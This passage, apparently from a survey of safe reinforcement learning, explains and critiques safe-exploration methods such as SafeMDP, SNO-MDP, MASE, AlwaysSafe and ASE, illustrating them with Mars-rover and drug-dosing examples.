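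*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. It proves that if the enlarged problem has any feasible policy, some randomised policy that depends only on the current enlarged state is optimal. The accumulated cost can be calculated from the history, so including it adds no new information, but it saves the agent from remembering the whole history.

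Sootla and colleagues use the same idea for a limit on the total cost of every course. Their state includes the remaining safety budget z, which starts at the limit d and changes at each step according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor for the safety cost. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent causes one unit of damage today and γ is 0.9. The remaining 4 units become 4.44 tomorrow, because damage tomorrow counts for less. Without discounting, the budget would simply fall to 4.

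The agent receives an infinite penalty if z falls below zero. Since costs are never negative, a trajectory that exceeds the budget d cannot get back within it, so keeping the total cost within d is the same as keeping z at or above zero after every step. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinite expected penalty. If some policy has a finite expected result, the best policy in the enlarged problem is also the best policy that satisfies the original limit with probability one.

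The enlarged problem has no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. These algorithms cannot handle infinite numbers, so Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a large number n. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the exact problem as n grows. For any fixed n, an agent may still accept a small risk of exceeding the budget if enough reward depends on it, just as the agent in the treatment example accepts the high dose when the penalty is below 5. In the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned when n was 10,000 or more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

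They tested three model-free algorithms with this change on a pendulum swing-up task. Each algorithm had 500 test runs, from five separate trainings, and stayed within the budget in all of them. Even if those runs were independent, a violation rate of 0.6% would be compatible with the results at 95% confidence. In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget. "Almost surely safe" therefore describes the ideal problem, and a trained agent may only come close to it.

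The extra variable also makes one policy usable for different limits, because the limit is the starting value of z. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60. Without the budget in the state, agents on the double pendulum became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. However, each additional limit adds a variable and slows learning. Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training, so it does not by itself provide safe exploration.

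### Seven formulations and their conversions

The survey by Wachi and colleagues maps the relations between seven common constraints. In the table, dₜ is a limit that may change from step to step.

| Constraint | Requirement | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | Converts to expected cost at each step |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[number of visits] ≤ d | Special case of expected total cost |
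| Whole-course chance constraint | Pr(any unsafe state) ≤ δ | Follows if expected visits are at most δ |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Covers both expected totals |
| Almost-sure total cost | Σ cₜ ≤ d with probability one | Converts to almost-sure cost at each step |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | cₜ ≤ d with probability one for every t | Special case of changing limits |
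| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limits | cₜ ≤ dₜ with probability one for every t | Covers the other two almost-sure constraints |

The conversions from total costs to single-step costs use the remaining budget. Without discounting, the expected total cost is at most d exactly when the expected cost at each step is at most the expected remaining budget at that step, but the remaining budget depends on the policy.

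Suppose the doctor in the clinic chooses the treatment strength at each of three visits. The failure risk at each visit can be up to 6%, and the expected number of failures over all three may be at most 0.06. If the doctor takes a 2% risk at every visit, the converted limits are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. If the doctor takes no risk at the first two visits and a 6% risk at the last, the limit is 0.06 at every visit.

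No fixed limits could replace these. The limit on the total allows the doctor to take the full 6% risk at any one visit if the other two carry none. To permit all three of these plans, the fixed limits would have to be at least 0.06 at every visit, which would also permit a 6% risk at all three visits, for an expected total of 0.18. A fixed limit of 0.02 at each visit would keep the total within 0.06 but forbid all three plans.

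For almost-sure constraints, the converted limit is each patient's remaining budget, which depends on the history. Sootla and colleagues add this budget to the state, and the conversion works only if the policy can observe it.

Wachi and colleagues consider algorithms for step-wise constraints promising because such constraints are easier to handle than limits on a total. That seems right when the hospital sets a fixed limit for each dose. When the limits for each dose come from converting a limit on the total, the algorithm has to update them whenever the policy changes or track each patient's remaining budget, which brings back much of the difficulty of handling a total.

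If costs are non-negative, a policy that almost surely keeps the total cost within a limit also keeps the expected total cost within that limit. When the limit is zero, the two constraints are equivalent. The survey does not connect the expected-cost constraints with the almost-sure ones.

### Safe in every plausible model

The comparisons so far have assumed a known model. When the model is unknown, a rule may concern either the randomness of outcomes or uncertainty about the model itself. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that researchers use "chance-constrained MDP" both for constraints on the cost a course of action actually incurs and for constraints on uncertain cost or reward parameters.

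Suppose a doctor knows that a treatment harms 5% of patients. A second treatment has a 95% chance of harming nobody and a 5% chance of harming everyone. A patient about to receive either treatment faces a 5% risk. But a rule that requires 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1% rejects the first treatment and accepts the second. A rule that limits the failure rate to 5% in every possible model does the opposite.

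A model set is one sound way to connect these ideas. If the set contains the true model with 95% confidence, then a policy that satisfies the safety rule in every model in the set also satisfies it in reality with at least 95% confidence, because the policy is safe whenever the set contains the true model.

The reverse does not hold, because a policy can be safe with 95% probability and still be unsafe in some models in the set. For example, if there are 100 equally plausible models, a policy that is unsafe only in models 1 to 5 is safe with 95% probability. If the model set consists of models 1 to 95, the set also has 95% probability, but the policy fails the test because it is unsafe in five of those models.

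The stricter test has an advantage when the agent compares many policies. If it tests 20 unsafe policies separately, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, one will pass on average. The stricter test checks all 20 against the same model set, so if that set contains the true model, no unsafe policy can pass, however many the agent tries.

The total risk still has to include the chance that the true model lies outside the set. If the doctor treats 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the set contains the true model, and the policy's failure risk is at most 10% in every model in the set, the overall risk could be as high as 14.5%, assuming the policy is certain to fail if the true model lies outside the set.

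Even under the no-failure rule, the policies an agent allows can depend on how it combines the models. Suppose that in one model the high dose can strain the kidneys, but strained kidneys always recover. In another, the high dose never causes strain, but strained kidneys can fail. The high dose is safe for an ill patient in both models. An agent that pools all the transitions that either model allows finds a path from the high dose through strain to kidney failure, so it forbids the dose. Pooling transitions is safe but can be stricter than checking each model separately.

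## Judging unvisited states by their similarity to visited ones

An agent needs prior knowledge to judge states it has never visited, but researchers disagree about how much it needs and in what form. The most common assumption is that nearby states are about equally safe. For example, the ground one metre ahead is usually about as steep as the ground here.

### How far a measurement reaches

Suppose each state s has a safety value g(s), and the agent must stay in states where this value is at least a threshold h. The agent does not know g, but it can measure it, with some error, in the states it visits. The assumption then becomes a limit on how fast g can change, known as *Lipschitz continuity*:

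|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · dist(s, s′).

Here dist is the distance between two states, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest possible change in safety per unit of distance. If l(s′) is a lower bound on the safety of a visited state s′, then for any other state s

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · dist(s, s′).

The first step follows from the limit on change and the second from the lower bound. The agent can therefore certify s as safe without visiting it if l(s′) − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one visited state s′.

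With a lower bound of 5, L = 1 and a threshold of 3, the agent can certify every state within a distance of 2. At exactly that distance, the safety value could have fallen to 3, which still meets the threshold. If the agent goes there and finds a lower bound of 4.5, it can certify states up to 1.5 further on, but if the bound is 3.1, it can go only 0.1 further. Its steps get shorter as the lower bound approaches the threshold, and it never enters an unsafe state as long as L and the bounds are right.

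### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* presents SafeMDP, an algorithm based on this rule. An action taken in a given state always has the same result, which the agent knows, so only the safety values are unknown. The agent also starts with a few states it knows are safe.

The bounds come from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the safety values of two states are correlated, usually depending on their distance. After some measurements, the process gives each state a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the bounds are

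μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where a larger β makes the agent more cautious. With a common kernel, an exact measurement cuts the standard deviation to 10% of its original value at a tenth of the kernel's *length scale*, the distance over which values stay similar. At a full length scale, 80% of the original uncertainty remains.

SafeMDP repeats five steps:

1. It updates the bounds for every state and keeps the tightest ones so far, so the certified safe set never shrinks.
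2. It applies the certification rule to find new states that meet the threshold.
3. It keeps only those that it can reach in one step from the existing set and from which it can return there through certified states.
4. It looks for *expanders*, states in the set where a good enough measurement would certify something new.
5. It takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest bounds and measures the safety value there.

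The third step matters because a state can meet the threshold and still trap the agent, as the craters do in Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation. Their method required only that the agent be likely to return, but SafeMDP can require a definite route back because the result of each action is known in advance.

The fourth step keeps the agent from taking measurements that cannot certify new states. Suppose the nearest uncertified state is 2 away, with L = 1 and a threshold of 3 as before. A state with bounds of 3.5 and 6 is an expander, because a value of 6 would certify states up to a distance of 3. If the bounds were 4 and 4.1, the state would not be an expander, because even a value of 4.1 would certify states only up to a distance of 1.1. The algorithm stops when the bounds of every expander are at most ε apart.

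The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it could safely reach if it measured safety to an accuracy of ε. The guarantee covers the worst case only within the confidence bounds, because the agent assumes the lowest safety value that the bounds allow at each state and the steepest fall that L allows between states. With probability up to δ, some state's true safety value lies outside its bounds, and then nothing limits how many unsafe states the agent enters. The proof also assumes that L is correct, so δ does not include the risk that L is wrong.

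### A rover near a crater

The paper tested SafeMDP on real height measurements from a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold allowed only 25, which limited it to climbing 47 cm per step instead of 58 cm. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could enter but not leave. Each method had up to 525 rounds and stopped at its first unsafe move.

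| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without the return requirement | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The results show that the agent needs both the threshold and the return requirement, but they do not test the theorem. The theorem requires

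βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular the safety function can be and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide. For δ = 5% and γₜ = 1, β is already above 8,000 at the first measurement, which puts the lower bound about 90 standard deviations below the mean. A rover that cautious would hardly move. The experiment used β = 2 instead, or 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls below such a bound about 8% of the time. It also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to find expanders.

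The choice of kernel is another weakness. The paper reports that the kernel's settings had to be tuned to make the rover both safe and able to explore. They cannot be tuned this way for a rover on unknown ground, because that requires already knowing which settings lead to accidents.

### Reward after safety

SafeMDP maps the safe region but does not optimize reward within it. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a second stage that does. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified safe set much as SafeMDP does, then searches for the policy with the highest reward inside it. In the second stage, it sets each state's reward to its upper confidence bound, which draws the agent towards states with high or uncertain rewards. Exploring these states is safe because they all lie inside the certified set.

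Mapping the whole safe region can take a long time, and much of it may be useless, so SNO-MDP can stop early. To decide when, it makes a trial plan that assumes the lowest rewards compatible with the data for certified states and the highest for states that may be safe but are uncertified. Suppose a certified state offers at least 8 points per step and no uncertified state can offer more than 7. The trial plan then stays in the certified set even though these assumptions favour leaving it, so certifying more states cannot improve the result.

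Wachi and Sui prove that, with or without early stopping, the final policy is close to the best policy that stays within the region the agent can safely reach and certify from its starting states. They also propose a faster version that gives uncertified states less weight if they are unlikely to turn out safe, but it loses the guarantee on reward.

One test used Martian terrain divided into a 40 by 30 grid. An agent that knew all the rewards and safety values from the start scored 1.00. SNO-MDP scored 0.49 when it mapped the whole safe region first, 0.78 with early stopping and 0.81 with the faster version. SafeMDP, which ignores reward, scored 0.34. None of the methods took an unsafe action, so early stopping improved the reward in this test without reducing safety.

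### A cheaper estimate

Standard Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates a state's safety from the weighted average of all measurements within a fixed distance λ of it. A new measurement changes only a few running totals for nearby states, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

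The error of this estimate comes partly from measurement noise, which shrinks with more data, and partly from averaging over states up to a distance λ away, whose true safety may differ. The second part is L · λ and does not shrink with more data. In the first experiment, a grid of 400 squares with L = 0.08, λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives an error margin of 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, with a lower limit of 0.08.

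The method assumes that the designer knows L, but it does not need the additional limit B on the safety function. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold. In that case, every certified state is safe by induction, because the starting states are safe and the certification rule can add only safe states when every state already in the certified set is safe.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with the early-stopping version of SNO-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where one sixth of the squares were unsafe.

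| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, safety stage | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, reward stage | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The saving in time is convincing because it follows from the design of the method. The other figures need more caution. A 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct certified squares. SNO-MDP is also designed to stop expanding its certified set once it predicts no further gain in reward, so a smaller set is not necessarily a fault. Murali and colleagues could not reproduce SNO-MDP's results with its published settings and had to choose new ones, which may have affected the violation and reward they report for it.

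They acknowledge that their own method needs more measurements because it expands the safe set more cautiously. The method suits a rover with a weak processor and plenty of time. In medicine, where each measurement may mean treating another patient, the Gaussian process seems the better choice even if it takes ten seconds longer.

### When actions go astray

SafeMDP and both of its successors assume that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. This assumption can fail in practice. For example, a rover on sand may slide sideways into an unintended square. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for random transitions with known probabilities. It certifies states in the same way but changes the requirements for reaching them and returning.

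To go to a new state, the agent needs an action whose every possible outcome is safe and allows a return. To find the states that allow a return, the algorithm starts with all the states that meet the safety threshold. It keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it outside the remaining candidates. It repeats this test until it removes no more states, much as in backward pruning. For example, a rover that gets closer to home on only one attempt in ten, and otherwise slides around on safe ground, may take a long time but will get home with probability one.

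They tested this method in eight simulated landscapes. The rover moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to one side or the other. In 80 runs, it always reached its goal and never entered an unsafe state. An earlier method that planned as if every move would succeed reached the goal in 35% of runs and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. With zero violations in 80 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 3.7%.

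For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues drop the guaranteed return because tracking exact sets of states would take too much computation. They must also ensure that the path between two safe points is safe. If both points are exactly at the threshold, the safety value between them can fall below it by at most L times half the step length. Raising the threshold by that amount makes the whole path safe.

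In 425 runs, this version entered an unsafe state 6.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the earlier method. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. Letting the agent lower its confidence requirement whenever it got stuck increased the share of runs that reached the goal from 70% to 88%, but violations rose to 9.9%. A designer who allows this loosens the safety rule during the run, and should report both the starting and final confidence levels.

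### When no action passes

Except for Shinde and colleagues' version for continuous states, the methods described so far plan a way back before the agent moves. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) uses an emergency stop instead. Its method, MASE, combines an ordinary reward-maximizing learning algorithm with an estimate of the safety cost and its uncertainty. MASE can run without a model of where actions lead, but it requires a margin Γ(s, a) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost of every state-action pair lies within Γ of the estimate. One version of MASE gets this margin from a Gaussian process.

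The agent may choose only actions whose estimated cost plus the margin Γ is within the current limit. Suppose the limit on a toxicity score is 0.4. The agent may choose a low dose with an estimate of 0.2 and a margin of 0.1, because its cost is at most 0.3. It may not choose a high dose with an estimate of 0.35 and a margin of 0.2, because its cost could be as high as 0.55.

If no action passes in the next state, the agent stops without acting and returns to the starting state for a new episode. The learning algorithm receives a penalty for the action that led there, equal to a constant divided by the smallest margin among the available actions. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 when the smallest margin is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. Early in training, the agent often stops even though a safe action exists, but the margins are wide, so the penalty is small. Once the margins are narrow,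 a stop probably means the agent has reached a dangerous state. The algorithm also recalculates old penalties as the margins shrink, so early false alarms do not permanently distort learning.

Wachi and colleagues prove that MASE keeps every step within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The best policy under the penalties is also the best policy for the original problem if the margins become narrow enough, the penalty constant is large enough, and that policy always stays some distance inside the limit.

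Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two simulated robot tasks with a limit of 20 units of safety cost per episode, where each unsafe step added one unit. MASE never exceeded the limit, while all four comparison methods did during training. But because a step can add at most one unit, MASE allows every action until less than one unit remains. An agent that stopped at that point would also stay within the limit, so the result is better evidence for the emergency stop than for the uncertainty estimate. MASE's final policies also earned less reward than those of the other methods. Wachi and colleagues say this is probably because frequent stops kept it from exploring.

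The emergency stop must be available in every state and always work. A simulator can be reset at any time, and a factory robot can often be switched off. A patient with strained kidneys has no such option, since withholding the drug still carries a 20% risk of failure. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops can be expensive when they require human help, and suggest that the agent could learn its own way back to the starting state. But the agent would then have to solve the problem of returning, which the stop was meant to avoid.

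### If L is too low

Suppose the designer sets L = 1 but the true value is 2. With a lower bound of 5 and a threshold of 3, the agent certifies every state within a distance of 2, but a state at that distance could have a safety value of only 1. With the true L, the agent would certify only states within a distance of 1. On a map, those states cover a quarter of the area it has certified, and any state in the other three quarters may be unsafe.

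Murali and colleagues consider L easier to estimate from data than the limit B that other methods need. Data can show that an estimate of L is too low, when two measured states differ by more than it allows, but not that it is high enough, because the steepest change may lie where the agent has not been. An agent that stays in gentle terrain will tend to underestimate L, so it will be overconfident when it reaches the first steep slope.

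A Gaussian process can fail in the same way if its length scale is too long. Suppose the designer assumes a length scale of 10 when the true one is 1. At a distance of 1 from an exact measurement, the agent calculates that 10% of its original uncertainty remains, when the correct figure is 80%, so its safety margin is eight times too narrow. Shinde and colleagues warn that overly long length scales can lead to unsafe actions, while overly short ones make the agent too cautious.

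Setting L very high avoids this danger but can stop exploration. With L = 5, a bound of 5 certifies states only up to a distance of 0.4, so on a grid with squares one unit apart, the agent would never leave its starting states. Yang and colleagues' agent got stuck similarly when its assumed limit was only slightly too high.

### If safety changes abruptly

No finite Lipschitz constant L is correct if safety jumps suddenly in a continuous state space. A grid always has a correct L, but one sharp drop can make it too large to be useful. If safety falls by 10 units between two neighbouring squares, L must be at least 10 across the whole grid. With a safety threshold of 3, the agent then needs a lower bound of 13 on the current square's safety to certify the next one, even far from the drop, where safety barely changes. Murali and colleagues suggest using separate local values of L in future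 work, but the designer would then have to know roughly where the sharp drops are.

A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel handles the cliff badly for a different reason. Every measurement on the flat ground above it makes the agent more confident that the next square is flat too, so the agent is most confident just before the edge. Similarly, a drug might be harmless until the dose exceeds the liver's capacity to break it down, and then become toxic with a small further increase. Knowing that higher doses are never safer would still help, because that ordering holds however abruptly toxicity rises.

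Designers can sometimes choose a smoother safety signal. In another experiment, Shinde and colleagues had a simulated robot arm push its way past bottles without tipping any by more than 18 degrees. A bottle does not tip until the arm touches it, so the tipping angle gives no warning. They therefore added a cost that rises gradually as the arm approaches. In 55 runs, the method tipped a bottle too far in 3.6% of cases, compared with 51% for a version that ignored randomness. It tipped none too far when it assumed more randomness. A blood marker that rises well before the kidneys fail could serve the same purpose for a patient, though some harms may have no such marker.

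The recorded state can also omit a factor that sharply changes safety. Two patients of the same age, weight and kidney function are at distance zero if these are the only measurements, yet one may be allergic to the drug. No value of L can account for this difference, because the allergy is not part of the state.

### If an unsafe region lies in between

Suppose a drug is safe below 10 mg and between 20 and 30 mg, but causes dangerous side effects between 10 and 20 mg. (This could happen if only the higher dose suppresses the reaction that the drug itself provokes.) An agent that starts with low doses can never certify the higher range by distance alone, even if it could switch directly from 5 mg to 25 mg. If L is correct, every dose within the certified distance of a measured dose is safe, so the certified range around a low dose can never extend past 10 mg.

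Suppose two safe plains are separated by a ravine that the rover cannot safely cross. SafeMDP's guarantee of full exploration covers only the plain where the rover starts, and SNO-MDP's guarantee of nearly optimal reward is also relative to that plain. Even if the far side offers ten times the reward, the rover can satisfy both guarantees without crossing. It could explore the far side separately if someone supplied a safe starting point there, but measurements on the near side cannot provide one, even if the ground across the ravine is exactly like ground the rover has already crossed.

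## Using factored, analogous and linear structure

The rover at the ravine is stuck because it can relate one patch of ground to another only by distance. A designer may know a better relation. If slipping depends on slope and soil rather than position, what the rover has learned on its own side also applies to ground on the far side with similar slope and soil, however far away it is.

### A small safety model inside a large one

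A hospital chart with ten yes-or-no entries, such as fever, dehydration and strained kidneys, describes 1,024 possible patient states. An agent that learned about each state separately would need data on all of them. A *factored* model instead lists the *parents* of each entry, the entries whose values today determine its value tomorrow:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(s′[Xᵢ] | s[Pa(Xᵢ)], a),

where s[Xᵢ] is the value of entry Xᵢ in state s and Pa(Xᵢ) are its parents.

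*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses this structure to separate the entries relevant to safety from the rest. It starts with the entries that directly affect the safety cost, then repeatedly adds their parents until no new entries appear. Suppose the cost depends only on whether the kidneys are strained, strain depends on the dose, dehydration and earlier strain, and dehydration depends only on itself. The safety model then needs only strain and dehydration, so it has 4 states instead of 1,024. The other eight entries can still matter for the reward.

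The saving is larger when fewer entries are connected to safety. If fever causes dehydration, fever must also be included, along with its causes. Most things in a sick body eventually affect the kidneys, so the method seems better suited to one of Simão and colleagues' examples, a robot arm that must not overheat, where the location of the arm's target doesn't affect the motor's temperature.

Their algorithm, also called AlwaysSafe, assumes that the agent knows the small model exactly, including its probabilities and costs, but has to learn the rewards and the other transitions. The agent plans with a linear program like the one for average harm, but with two sets of frequencies. One set covers the full states and uses optimistic estimates. The other covers the small model, uses the known probabilities, and must satisfy the limit on expected cost. The frequency of an action in a state of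 the small model must equal its total frequency in all the matching full states.

The solution contains two policies. The *abstract policy* uses only the safety entries of the state, and its expected cost stays within the limit whatever the unknown transitions are. The *ground policy* uses the whole state and can earn more reward, but it can also exceed the cost limit because it relies on optimistic estimates.

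A two-step example from the paper, recast in medical terms, shows the difference. In it, 90% of patients turn out to have infection A and the rest infection B. A strong drug cures only A and always causes a day of nausea, while a mild drug cures only B and causes none. Nausea must not exceed an average of 0.1 days per patient. The best plan gives the mild drug to everyone with B and the strong drug to one in nine patients with A, which cures 20% of all patients. The safety model leaves out the type of infection, because the strong drug causes nausea either way. The abstract policy therefore gives the strong drug to one patient in ten regardless of type and the mild drug to the rest, which cures 18%.

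Now suppose the agent knows only that between 80% and 100% of patients have infection A. Being optimistic, it plans for 80%. The resulting ground policy gives the strong drug to one in eight patients with A, which raises average nausea to 0.1125 days, above the limit.

One remedy is to use the ground policy only if it stays within the limit under every model compatible with the data, and the abstract policy otherwise. But the best plan reaches the limit, so even slight uncertainty makes it fail this test. A second version of AlwaysSafe therefore lowers the limit it plans for until the ground policy passes. In the example, with a planning limit of 0.08, the agent gives the strong drug to one in ten patients with A, which would be acceptable even if everyone had A. This plan cures 19% of patients, and the figure approaches 20% as the agent learns more.

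Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They tested AlwaysSafe on this example and two other small problems, with 100 runs each, and it kept to the limit throughout. In the two problems where the safety model left something out, only the version with the lowered planning limit reached the best reward.

In the third problem, a walk along a cliff, an optimistic agent without a safety model exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes and lost more reward than AlwaysSafe. But every part of the state mattered for safety, so the "small" model was the full one, and AlwaysSafe knew all the transitions from the start while the other agent had to learn them. The experiments also used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires.

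### Practising near the ground

A tightrope walker who plans to cross between two towers first practises on a rope a few feet up. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, turn this idea into an algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). The designer supplies a function α that matches outcomes, such as a step forward on either rope, and a bound Δ on how much the probabilities of matching outcomes differ:

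Σ over s′ of |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ.

Here (s̃, ã) is the analogous state-action pair, and α(s′) is its outcome corresponding to s′. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is 0.

To be strictly safe, the agent has to know which outcomes are possible. ASE can learn this from an approximate analogy because it assumes a known lower bound ρ on all nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and Δ is at most ρ/4, or 0.025. If practice shows that a certain step never leads to a fall, the same step on the high rope leads to a fall with a probability of at most 2.5%. Any possible outcome has a probability of at least 10%, so a fall is impossible there too. As before, 29 trials without a fall exclude a 10% outcome with 95% confidence, and the walker can make all of them near the ground.

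The certified safe set starts with some pairs that the designer knows to be safe and among which the agent can move freely. It grows in four steps:

1. The agent combines its data on each pair with data from well-explored analogous pairs.
2. It considers an uncertified action in a state that the set already contains.
3. It looks for a way back. In every state that might follow, there must be a harmless action whose possible outcomes the agent knows, and so on until it is back in the set with probability one.
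4. If a way back exists, the new action and all the pairs along the way join the set.

The agent knows from the start which state-action pairs cause immediate harm, so it only has to learn which ones lead to harm later. The third step excludes those pairs in much the same way as backward pruning.

ASE expands the certified set selectively. It computes the policy that could earn the most reward given the data so far, whether or not it is safe, and lists the state-action pairs that this policy would visit. If the certified set contains them all, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise, it tries pairs that could help certify the missing ones.

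Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and the number of steps on which it falls more than ε short of the best safe policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. They believe ASE is the first algorithm with both guarantees for unknown, random transitions. The polynomial is large, and they do not claim it is tight. For 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = ρ = 0.1, the formula allows for about 280 million visits to each state-action pair, ignoring constants.

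The near-optimality claim also depends on a demanding assumption. At every stage of the certified set's growth, each state-action pair on the way back from the next safe action must have a close analogue already in the set. Otherwise the agent could get permanently stuck with a poor policy. The "best safe policy" is the best among those that can always return to the starting set. Taken literally, this excludes policies that cure a patient, unless the model treats the next patient's arrival as a return to the start.

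Roderick and colleagues also assume that the agent can travel between certified states in a reasonable time, which is a milder assumption than they suggest. A random walk with equal chances of going forward and back covers n steps in a time of order n², whereas they say it would take exponentially long and so violate the assumption. The time becomes exponential only if the agent tends to drift backwards.

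ASE was tested in two simulated worlds. The first had five islands of safe squares surrounded by dangerous ones, and the agent could jump between islands, which is the rover's problem at the ravine. The same action in nearby squares counted as analogous. The second was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, where the same action on the same surface counted as analogous at any horizontal position. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each method entered over five trials.

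| Method | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE (explores optimistically towards reward) | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max (explores everything) | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy (adds random actions) | 915 | 768 |

Roderick and colleagues also built safe versions of R-Max and ε-greedy by confining them to a safe set certified using the same analogies. These never entered an unsafe state either, but they took many more poor actions than ASE before settling on a good policy. The experiments are therefore good evidence for ASE's way of directing exploration but weaker evidence for safety, because the analogies suited both simulators and five clean trials rule out only a failure rate above 45% per trial.

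### From a few doses to all of them

Shared features make it possible to cover all states and actions with one formula. Suppose a drug's toxicity is

γ₁ · dose + γ₂ · dose · impairment,

where impairment measures how weak the patient's kidneys are, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are unknown. A patient with healthy kidneys (impairment 0) has a toxicity of 0.1 at 10 mg, so γ₁ is 0.01. A patient with an impairment of 1 has a toxicity of 0.15 at 5 mg, so γ₂ is 0.02. These two exact measurements determine the toxicity of every dose for every patient. With a limit of 0.4, the highest safe dose is 40 mg for healthy kidneys and 8 mg for an impairment of 2, even though nobody has yet treated a patient with such weak kidneys.

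In general, the cost is ⟨φ(s, a), γ⟩, where φ lists n known features, γ lists their n unknown weights, and the brackets stand for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. When measurements are noisy, the agent estimates the weights by least squares and certifies an action if

⟨φ(s, a) − φ(s, a₀), γ̂⟩ + β · ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a₀)‖ ≤ τ.

Here γ̂ is the estimate, a₀ is an action already known to be safe in state s, and τ is the gap between the cost of a₀ and the limit. The second term is the error margin. The norm ‖·‖ in this term gives little weight to directions the agent has measured often and much weight to the others, and β sets the confidence level.

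Suppose 100 patients with healthy kidneys take 5 mg each, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent allows for two standard errors. It estimates γ₁ as 0.01 ± 0.002. With a limit of 0.2, it can certify doses up to 0.2/0.012, or 16.7 mg, more than three times the dose anyone has taken. But these patients provide no information about γ₂, so the agent cannot yet certify any new dose for a patient with weak kidneys.

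In a *linear MDP*, the rewards and transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Researchers judge learning methods by their *regret*, the total reward lost while learning compared with the best safe policy. If regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode approaches zero. The methods need the initial safe action a₀, such as withholding the drug, because before the first measurement the error margin is too wide to certify any other action as safe.

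### When an action removes all later safe actions

An algorithm that Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang published in 2021 assumes that every state has a safe action, so it can check each step separately. The strained state violates this assumption. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, allow for states without any safe action. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the last step of an episode and certifies an action only if it meets two conditions:

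- For every possible next state, the estimated cost plus the error margin is within the limit.
- Every possible next state has a certified action of its own.

This is backward pruning with estimated costs. The high dose for an ill patient can meet the first condition, but it fails the second because strain may follow.

LSVI-NEW requires the agent to know which next states are possible, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe method can learn well without this knowledge, because an agent may never try the best action if it wrongly expects danger, and it will run into dangers it overlooks. LSVI-NEW also needs one complete safe plan for the episode, with known costs.

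Shi and colleagues assume that the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions, with unknown weights (a *linear mixture MDP*). They reject the ordinary linear MDP, arguing that an agent in it can eventually get from any state to any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. This claim seems too strong, because any finite MDP becomes a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own feature, and in the treatment example low doses never lead to kidney failure.

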